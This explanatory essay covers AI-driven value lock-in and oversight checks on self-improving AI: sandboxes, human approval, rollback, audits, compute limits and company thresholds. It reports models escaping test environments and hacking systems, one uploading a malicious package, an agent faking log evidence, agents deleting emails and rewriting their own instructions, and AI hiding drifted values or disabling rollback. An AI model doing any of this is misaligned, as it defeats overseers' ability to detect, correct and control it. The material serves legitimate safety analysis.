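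Slowing down can still be worthwhile if it makes screening possible. At half speed, with a screen that removes 90 per cent of the bad steps, only 13 per cent of runs end badly. At a tenth of the speed, with the same screen, the share is back to 35 per cent. But if the outside danger is 100 times smaller, only about 5 per cent of screened runs at that speed end badly. Whether to go slowly therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without the search, and on whether people use the time to get better at recognising bad steps.

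Whether to continue the search also depends on how much people value what it might bring. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants everyone to be as well off as possible and must decide how much risk of extinction to accept in return for faster growth. The decision depends on a number, θ, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how much good more consumption can do, and the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If θ is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount depends more strongly on how fast the economy would grow. So two people who agree on every probability in this section could still disagree about whether to continue the search.

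## How could a discovery fix power or values in place for a very long time?

A discovery that gave someone permanent control would be unprecedented. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give four reasons why governments have fallen or changed: outsiders intervene, leaders age and die, new technology favours different values, and people rebel. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all four, so how long past regimes lasted is weak evidence of how long future ones will last.

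Removing just one of these causes might have little effect. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A drug that stopped ageing would therefore probably not create a permanent dictatorship by itself.

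### A government staffed by AI

Suppose a world government wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It could do so in four steps:

1. *Storage.* The government trains an AI system to understand exactly what the constitution means, and keeps many copies of it.
2. *Alignment.* It builds other AI systems that want to enforce the constitution, and gives them every job on which its survival depends, including those of soldiers and police.
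3. *Checking.* It regularly resets these systems to an earlier state, and starts up fresh copies of the original to check their decisions.
4. *Dominance.* It uses its military and economic lead to stop anyone from building a rival power.

Storage is the easiest step. A stored mind could answer questions that the people who wrote a constitution never considered. The government would have to protect that mind from small errors, which it could do by comparing copies. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, and once a year the government restores whatever value most of the copies have. With three copies, a given bit goes wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 41 copies, the government could keep a quadrillion bits for a billion years, with about a one in 4.5 million chance that any of them ends up wrong. Modern error-correcting codes need much less storage than this.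 The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent, so the government would have to keep the copies far apart.

The second step assumes that someone learns to give AI systems the intended goals. Nobody can do this reliably yet, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only an easy version of the problem. The systems need to be only about as capable as people. They can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant government could ban faster rivals. Their values need only be close enough to the original values that their makers prefer them to those of unknown future generations.

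Keeping those values stable is harder, because an AI system has to learn to do its job, and learning could change its values. For example, a constitution might include the instruction "preserve democracy", and people might then invent minds that can copy themselves just before an election. The government would have to decide whether every copy gets a vote. The government could start several copies of the original system, explain the problem to each in a different order, and check whether they agree. If they don't, it could choose a safe option and avoid similar questions in future, in the extreme case by stopping all philosophy and invention.

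A majority vote among copies removes random changes in values, but copies of the same mind will tend to find the same arguments persuasive. If one new problem in a million shifts all the copies' values in the same direction, those values will last a million new problems on average, however many copies vote. A system whose values have changed might also hide it by behaving well until it received a signal that its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The government could supervise the system whenever it met such an input, or inspect its internal workings, but nobody knows how readable future AI systems will be.

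The last step assumes that the government already has uncontested dominance. To keep it, the government would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It might do this by having an AI system watch every person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, so renting that much for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell 300-fold, the top of the paper's range for a decade, the cost would be about $2.3 trillion a year. A government could probably manage with much less surveillance.

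### How long could it last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could simply stagnate. They put the probability that a society could stay stable for a trillion years at 20 per cent or more, and think it more likely than not if alien civilisations don't interfere.

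For lock-in to last even a few million years, civilisation would have to be harder to destroy than ours is. The paper cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, or destroying civilisation beyond recovery, this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, there would be a 63 per cent chance of such a disaster within a million years. AI systems would be harder to destroy, since they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun.

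In *AGI and Lock-in*, the main uncertainty about military threats is cybersecurity, because one successful attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. Aliens could also be stronger than anyone on Earth when they arrive, though according to the paper that will probably take billions of years. Eventually, the universe will run out of usable energy.

If moral realism is true and careful reasoning leads everyone to the same values, an institution that keeps reflecting might not be able to lock in the values it started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to examine certain questions could lock in values other than those reasoning leads to.

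### Which discoveries would make control last?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill discusses AI-enforced constitutions along with several other ways in which early events could shape the whole future. Each would become possible through a different kind of discovery:

| Mechanism | What someone would have to discover | Why change might slow or stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | How to set an AI system's goals reliably | The original interpreter never dies |
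| Very long lives | A treatment for ageing, or a way to run a person's mind on a computer | The same people stay in power |
| Designed successors | How to choose what new minds will want | Each generation keeps its makers' values |
| Strong self-modification | How to edit beliefs and desires precisely | People can make their convictions permanent |
| Technological maturity | Nearly everything that anyone could discover | No invention upsets the existing order |
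| Concentrated power | A weapon or an AI advantage that rivals can't match | No competitor forces a change |
| Defence that beats attack | Very strong defences, or a way to settle other star systems | Nobody can take territory by force |

Several of these discoveries would be much more powerful together. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A coup would then have required some copies to rebel against others. That could still have happened, since each copy might have wanted to be the one in charge.

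A dictator who could design future citizens and choose what they wanted would not need to watch or oppress them, because they would sincerely support the regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if parents could choose their children's moral views. Moral progress may depend partly on children growing up to disagree with their parents. If parents in slave-owning societies had been able to make that choice, there might have been far fewer abolitionists.

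Adults might also fix their own values. A religious person could remove their capacity to doubt their faith, and social pressure might lead many others to make themselves unable to doubt their political loyalties. Someone who wants to obey a certain teacher may also want never to lose that desire, which gives them a reason to make it permanent. Such choices would affect the long-run future mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

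A dictator could in principle give up power or think carefully about what is good. But MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and they would never have to listen to an opposing argument. Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone doesn't show that people would lose control permanently, because one also has to explain why every means of correcting the situation would fail. The other mechanisms in the table might explain this, since a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and no need for a successor would have little to fear from mutinies or succession struggles.

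Strong defences could preserve a division of power rather than one ruler's control. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be easier to defend than to conquer, although he isn't confident. An attacker would have to cross many light years in view of the defender, and could see only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could also surround its system with dust, which would hit a fast-moving ship with the force of small nuclear explosions. Whoever settled a star system first might therefore keep it indefinitely.

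Space settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up industry. Sending a small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take no more than minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. In November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They considered whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. They also discussed whether dominance in space could undermine nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to undermine it but not to use that capability.

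Even perfect defences would only protect people's control of what they hold. People could still persuade their neighbours, trade territory or give it away, so a defensive advantage alone would not lock in values.

### From ten years to for ever

A ruler doesn't need all these discoveries at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can expect to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name comes from the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year, even without a cure for ageing. Similarly, a regime might pass the point of no return long before anyone knows how to make it permanent.

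Whether the regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risks fall. Suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, another 10 per cent in the next 20, then in the next 40, and so on. They have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion, but they will certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, they have an 81 per cent chance of staying in power for ever. To have a chance of lasting for ever, the regime must therefore become safer from one period to the next, even as the periods get longer.

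Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a shorter route to lock-in, in which a dictator secures ten years in power, uses them to secure 20 more, and gains access to AGI during that time. A discovery could start this process even if it couldn't sustain it. For example, a new surveillance method might be useful for only a decade, but its use in that decade could determine who controls the first AGI.

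The process could also start with good intentions. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, which helped those values last for more than 250 years. MacAskill suggests that the founders may have shaped the very long-run future if the country leads the development of AI and builds those values into lasting institutions.

### A ruler, an AI system or nobody

An AI system that gained control against people's wishes could take the steps to an AI-enforced constitution without a human ruler, by storing its goals, copying itself and suppressing rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people keep building more capable AI systems without learning to align them, this outcome is more likely than humans carrying on as before.

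*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI system obsessed with a single goal would be too inept to take over. According to the paper, strong pressure to maximise one quantity leads a system to exploit loopholes, and broad aims such as gaining power involve more possibilities than it could work through. The paper concludes that such a system is astronomically unlikely to become able to exterminate humanity. This is a reasonable objection to the crudest version of a paperclip maximiser, but it is much weaker against an AI system with complex values and good judgement, which could lock in its values just as well.

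Competition could produce lock-in without any ruler. Today, new technology keeps changing which practices give a group an advantage, so no practice has long to spread. Assadi argues that if technology eventually stops advancing, competition could settle into an equilibrium in which the same practices stay dominant indefinitely. For example, groups that used the resources of space only to reproduce and expand might gradually replace groups that used them for anything else. Competition might also change what people want before they can stop it, so that even if they could then choose their future freely, they would choose it using values that competition had given them.

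Institutions, people and AI might also slow changes in one another's values. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* described a loop between users and AI, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds institutions to a similar model. Institutions influence people, people influence AI, and AI influences institutions, so a delay in one can hold back the others. People whose values are fixed have an especially large effect when they have many connections. The model describes slower change and doesn't show that values would stay the same for millions of years. But slower change could leave fewer people willing to object when somebody proposes making current values permanent.

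### How a search could end itself

In the earlier example, the battery company's program finds a material that makes one government's weapons impossible to defend against. The program kept the material only because it differed from earlier ones. The government realises that its rivals could soon find it too, so it bans similar research everywhere and tells its AI systems to enforce the ban. Officials mean the ban to be temporary, but they also tell the AI systems to reject any change that would weaken the government's security, and ten years later a proposal to lift the ban looks like such a change.

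The search ends there. The company wanted batteries, the program had no final goal, and the officials wanted to survive the next ten years, so nobody chose the values that now govern the world.

A self-improving system could also lock in its own goals. Suppose one rewrite in 1,000 happens to produce an agent that rejects all further changes to its goals. Once a line of agents acquires this trait, it never loses it. After 3,000 rewrites, a line has a 95 per cent chance of having fixed its goals, even if the trait makes the agents no better at anything. People could restart from an older agent in the archive, as long as they noticed the problem and still controlled the system.

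Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman apply similar reasoning to whole societies. If a society has a constant chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will eventually enter one. The society might stay open if that chance fell far enough, but then something would have to reliably keep it out of those states, which is itself a kind of stability. The argument gives no reason to expect the stable state to be a good one. As in the earlier model with two endings, if a permanent dictatorship is three times as likely each year as a permanent democracy, the society has a 75 per cent chance of ending as a dictatorship, even if almost everyone would prefer democracy.

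### How much could this century decide?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome, the variance would fall by a third. The expected fall would also be a third if events had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged.

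MacAskill doesn't show how he arrived at the figure, which is a judgement based on several claims that each seem plausible but uncertain. When he wrote, in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks AGI would probably cause an explosion of technological progress, which could bring many of the discoveries in the table within decades. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum post from the same month, he put the chance of such an explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

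He also expects people to use these discoveries to keep power, because rulers have often tried to. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Rulers who could live indefinitely would have even more reason to keep power, because they would enjoy the benefits themselves.

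The fraction would be different by other standards of value. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, a permanent dictatorship would change the variance little, because humanity would still exist. Forethought's 2026 paper claims less precisely that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. This is also a judgement rather than a calculation, but it gives anyone who already worries about extinction enough reason to take lock-in seriously.

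### Do the effects of our actions fade?

Many people doubt that anything done this century could predictably matter in a million years. Wars, empires and religions have changed the world, but their effects become harder to trace as other events interfere. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines one version of this doubt, which is that if long-run effects are nearly impossible to predict, the expected value of an action might depend mainly on its near-term effects, however much the far future matters.

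MacAskill replies that the causes of past change might come to an end. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. A commenter on his forum post argues more simply that changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in people's values. Those changes will probably slow down after a period of very rapid growth, and values would then change more slowly too.

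A small chance of permanence can outweigh everything else in such calculations. Suppose an action makes the world better, but each century there is a 1 per cent chance that something cancels its effect. The benefit lasts 100 centuries on average. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that nothing ever cancels the effect and civilisation lasts a billion years, the average rises to about 100,000 centuries, almost all of it from that chance of permanence. Someone could accept these numbers and still concentrate on the next few generations if they refuse to base decisions on unlikely but enormous benefits.

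People who think most effects fade often make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill thinks it is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth died, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then largely change who lives here, and to judge its long-run value we would have to predict whether humans would do better than their replacements. Anyone who makes that prediction can't consistently dismiss the long-run effects of a permanent dictatorship as too uncertain to consider.

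### Could anyone get far enough ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts several steps of the argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that immortality is not enough to take over the world or to keep one's values. Many immortal beings could compete with one another. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly, and old software eventually stops working even if nobody changes it.

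These are good objections to an argument based on immortality alone, but *AGI and Lock-in* also relies on resets and checks. A government that had stored its original AI system could repeatedly bring it back to inspect decisions, much as if a company could bring back its founders. Old software often fails because the machines and programs around it change, and a dominant government could prevent many such changes. Hanson would still be right if AI systems had to keep learning to stay useful and their values changed in ways that the original versions couldn't recognise.

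Hanson also thinks that only a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities could produce a takeover, which he doubts will happen. MacAskill's argument requires a lead that keeps growing, but not necessarily a sudden leap. Suppose two countries follow the same path one year apart, and each country's capability equals one divided by the number of years it has left on that path. When the leader has ten years left, it is only 10 per cent more capable than its rival. When it has one month left, it is 13 times as capable. Real growth would hit physical limits, and the follower could steal ideas, form alliances or attack before the gap became decisive. So the case for a permanent takeover depends heavily on whether progress accelerates faster than rivals can respond.

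Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on most of the world's great powers agreeing to create a dominant institution. He considers this utopian, especially while climate change puts those powers under stress. He adds that technology need not make people's values more alike, since writing greatly increased the variety of ideas. A technology's effect depends in large part on the institutions people build around it.

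Schliesser's point about agreement applies to the paper's main example, but countries that distrust one another might still cooperate. They could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise that none of them could later break. A single country could also fix its own constitution and either defend its territory indefinitely or dominate the others later. The result might be several permanent regimes with different values, which would preserve the diversity he cares about, but the people living under each regime might be unable to change it.

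Hanson also expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in about a billion years. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that aliens could end a locked-in regime. But a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, so this would hardly help the people living under the regime.

### When lock-in would be welcome

Most people would be glad if slavery could never return. Some kinds of stability might also be needed to stop a future dictator from permanently imposing worse values. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests making good institutions resistant to all changes except those that people endorse, such as the results of votes or moral reflection.

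A permanent ban, such as one on slavery, is hard to word precisely enough. A law against owning human beings might leave out artificial minds that can suffer, and a law against owning any mind might prohibit ordinary software if an AI guardian interpreted "mind" too broadly. Somebody would need the authority to correct the wording, but a future slave-owner could try to use that authority to repeal the ban. Permanent enforcement would also require a permanent power, which might enforce other rules too.

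*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how to weigh such risks. Suppose terrorists have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, and a strong world government could reduce that to zero. But the government would also become permanently more authoritarian, making all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Compared with a future in which humanity is certain to survive in freedom, the expected value is 99 per cent without the government and 95 per cent with it, so accepting the risk is better. If the chance of extinction were 6 per cent, the government would be better. Someone who valued freedom less, or thought that people could eventually reform the government, would accept it at a lower risk of extinction.

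## Which checks can be put on a self-improving search?

A world government strong enough to stop every terrorist is a drastic safeguard. Developers and national regulators can put milder checks on the search itself, before it finds anything that somebody would want to ban:

| Check | Failure it addresses | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | A candidate does damage while the system is testing it | The developer |
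| Human approval before the system keeps a change | A harmful change becomes part of the system | The developer, or a regulator for major changes |
| Evaluator that the system cannot edit | The system raises its score by making the test easier | The developer, or an outside tester |
| Rollback to an archived version | A flaw comes to light after the system has kept it | Whoever controls the archive |
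| Limit on computing power | The search runs faster than people can follow | The developer, a cloud provider or a regulator |
| Outside audit | The developer overlooks or hides a problem | An independent body, if the developer or the law lets it in |

### How the checks work and fail

An isolated test environment, or sandbox, is a computer system with no route to anything outside it. If a candidate deletes every file in a sandbox, the developer starts a fresh copy. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments, and in some cases hacked real systems while pursuing an objective. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos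 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

Tighter isolation might have prevented these escapes, but a search isolated from the world can't test whether its discoveries work there. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a way to study the gap between simulation and reality that takes few resources. Agents learn in a rough simulation and then move to a more accurate one, which stands in for reality. If behaviour that was safe in the first simulation becomes dangerous in the second, the developer has a warning, though reality may still differ from both.

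Human approval takes a lot of time. If the battery company's program tests 1,000 candidates a day and a chemist needs five minutes to review each one, a day's candidates take 83 hours to review. Reviewing only the 1 per cent that the program selects to keep takes 50 minutes, but by then the program has already tested all 1,000. This kind of approval therefore protects the archive but can't prevent harm during testing, which is what the sandbox is for.

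Ecoffet and colleagues hope that a model trained to predict human preferences could do most of the choosing. This would save money, but it would also reintroduce an automatic evaluator, and the search might learn to score well with it without producing what people prefer. Human approval also works only if the system requests it and people can stop the system when it doesn't. Sheth and colleagues recount that the user whose OpenClaw agent began deleting emails couldn't stop it remotely. OpenClaw add-ons called "Self-Evolve" let agents rewrite their own configuration, instructions and memory without asking for approval.

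An evaluator that the system can't edit prevents the crudest cheating, in which a system deletes the tests it fails. It doesn't stop a system from faking evidence, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when it removed the markers from its logs. Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept changes rose while correctness on outside tests fell. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) therefore add a "Goal Drift Index", which tracks how far a system's outputs have moved in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution, along with separate checks on safety-critical constraints. The index would suit a system that is supposed to keep doing the same job. But an open-ended search is meant to drift, so an alarm triggered by change would either go off constantly or have to be set so high that it missed real problems.

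Rollback works well if someone notices the flaw early. People took two weeks to notice that another OpenClaw agent was adding to its own instructions. A system that made 100 changes a day would have made 1,400 in that time, and the developer would have to discard them all or work out which ones depended on the flaw. Pu and colleagues report little evidence so far of successful repair across several generations of a system. They also warn that a system able to revise its own rollback or auditing procedures could disable them, so the archive has to be somewhere the search can't write to.

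Outsiders can enforce limits on computing power because large data centres are hard to hide. But a limit mostly gives people more time, which only postpones a bad outcome unless they use it to improve screening. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halves each year, the same limit allows eight times as much effective training after three years. Some important searches are also far too small to notice. The Claude agents that closed most of the gap in the experiment on weak supervisors used about $18,000 of computing.

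An outside audit is easier to trust if its evidence is public, but publishing the evidence may do harm. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, but it couldn't publish that evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercially convenient, but it may also be a good one, since a detailed public account of how a company automates its research would help others do the same. Letting an auditor see everything and publish its conclusions is a reasonable compromise, if the auditor is independent enough for people to trust.

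Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such outsiders monitor how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside monitoring would be better than having a copy of Claude rate Claude's share of the work. However, Anthropic granted this access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

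Several imperfect checks can be strong together. If a sandbox lets through 10 per cent of dangerous candidates, a reviewer misses 20 per cent of those and an auditor misses half of the rest, only 1 per cent get past all three. This assumes that the checks fail independently. If the reviewer and the auditor both rely on the same AI monitor that the sandbox uses, anything the monitor misses gets past all three checks, and the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

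### Selective discovery

All of these checks are meant to contain or catch a dangerous candidate after the search has produced it. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could avoid producing one. They use the term "selective discovery" for finding desirable designs without ever evaluating catastrophic ones.

They propose testing it with MAP-Elites, the algorithm that keeps the best design in each niche. In one existing version, a program breeds pictures, each niche is a kind of object, and an image-recognition network scores how convincingly a picture shows that object. The experimenter would give the search two lists of objects. The search would have to produce high-scoring pictures of everything on the first list, such as guitars and violins, and never produce one of anything on the second, such as rifles.

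It is difficult to keep a search away from forbidden designs because good designs often come from unexpected places. A picture of an alien's face once led to a picture of a car, and pictures of guitars might lead easily to pictures of rifles. The search can choose which niches to branch from, so it would have to learn which ones lead to useful designs without leading to forbidden ones. Ecoffet and colleagues think relationships in meaning between niches might help. They also propose a simpler test, in which novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

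The usual way to find out whether a behaviour will make a robot crash is to run it. To avoid crashes, the search needs a filter that predicts them and misses very few. Suppose the search proposes 10,000 behaviours, of which 1 per cent would cause a crash. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those lets one through on average, so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash. For a 95 per cent chance of no crashes, the filter would have to catch about 99.95 per cent of the behaviours that cause them.

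A robot's designers can train the filter on simulated crashes, but collecting training examples of dangerous organisms or weapons might be as bad as the failure the filter is meant to prevent. It would also be hard to show that the filter works, because 100 runs without a failure would show only that the chance of failure is probably below 3 per cent per run.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed these tests in 2020 but did not run them. Passing them would be good evidence that people can steer a search around dangers they have already thought of. But people write both lists in advance, and an open-ended search is valuable because it finds kinds of things that nobody has listed. The benchmark therefore can't cover something like Bostrom's hidden danger, which nobody would know to forbid.

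### When does ordinary AI development become self-improvement?

Regulators can't sensibly impose all these checks on everyone who uses AI to write code, so they have to draw a line somewhere. Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. When the institute started its research programme on the subject in August 2026, there were no agreed signals for closer monitoring or a pause, according to its *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

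Pu and colleagues draw the line by what the system can change. They write learning as

h = A(B, E)

where E is the system's experience, h is the behaviour it learns, and B is its inductive bias, meaning the preferences that guide its choice when several behaviours fit the same experience. Ordinary learning changes h. In recursive self-improvement, the system also improves B by itself, and can revise U, the procedure that updates B. Hyperagents have an editable improvement procedure, so they come much closer to this definition than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose diagnosis step was fixed.

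*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describing a spectrum of human involvement that runs from AI that writes code for filtering data to "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding.

The two distinctions can classify the same system differently. If a person approves every change a small hyperagent makes, it still counts as recursive under Pu and colleagues' definition, which allows for human approval, but it is far from full RSI. Both distinctions matter for safety because the system's ability to edit its improvement procedure affects how soon a test result goes out of date, and human involvement affects whether anyone would notice that it had.

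A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), combines the two in a scale that ties each level to safeguards:

1. *Ordinary help with research.* No extra limits.
2. *Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal.* The developer isolates the system and keeps logs.
3. *Forming its own hypotheses and changing its own structure.* The system has limited resources and permissions, and must pass outside tests.
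4. *Doing most of the research and development.* The developer needs a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. *Full recursive self-improvement.* Unsupervised development is banned in principle, and every experiment requires the highest security and a joint international assessment.

The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between levels 2 and 3, because it changed its own structure but pursued a fixed benchmark. Huxiu also proposes splitting up the loop, so that no single system does all the work of finding the fault, making the change and judging the result. This could reduce the danger at every level, including in systems assigned to the wrong level.

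### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

In their safety policies, the leading companies set their own thresholds for the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. They revise these policies often, and the wordings summarised here come from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

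| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | One year of progress equals two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
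| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates | AI can fully automate any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

A company whose AI doubled its rate of progress might meet Anthropic's upper threshold but still be far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, is close to a doubling, but its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, so it can't be used to determine whether the company has met its own threshold. Anthropic's measure also includes growth in computing power. The company estimated that effective training compute grew about 35-fold a year on average, so two years' progress in one year would be an increase of roughly 1,000-fold.

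The frameworks also differ in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's says the company will halt further development at the upper threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The other two mainly call for better protection against model theft, though Anthropic's lower threshold also requires a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable. All of these thresholds can apply to models that a company uses only internally, which is a strength. The weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds, measures its own models against them and can change the wording.

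### The slowdown of late 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop but argues that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

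Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small largely because the rest of the research continues, so the January run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers discover in those six weeks.

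They expect more from the waiting period:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even a short wait can matter. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets research back by w(1 − 1/s) days, because researchers can keep using the old model in the meantime. A 14-day wait for a model that doubles the speed therefore sets research back by seven days. The wait applies again to each new model, so four such generations would lose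 four weeks, whereas postponing a single run causes only one delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can cost a company much of its lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause that the chief executive announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could check whether the pause is real, if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

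OpenAI wants limits on capability itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards before each further step, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Eight days earlier the company's chief scientist had suggested a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

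L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.70, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would agree not to cross a given value until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

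People might not have long to prepare before a limit is reached. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If a limit were 0.05 below the current value, people would have more than two years to prepare at the old pace, but less than four months at the new one.

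Comparing companies is also hard because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 125 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token and the one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.625. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same secret test text.

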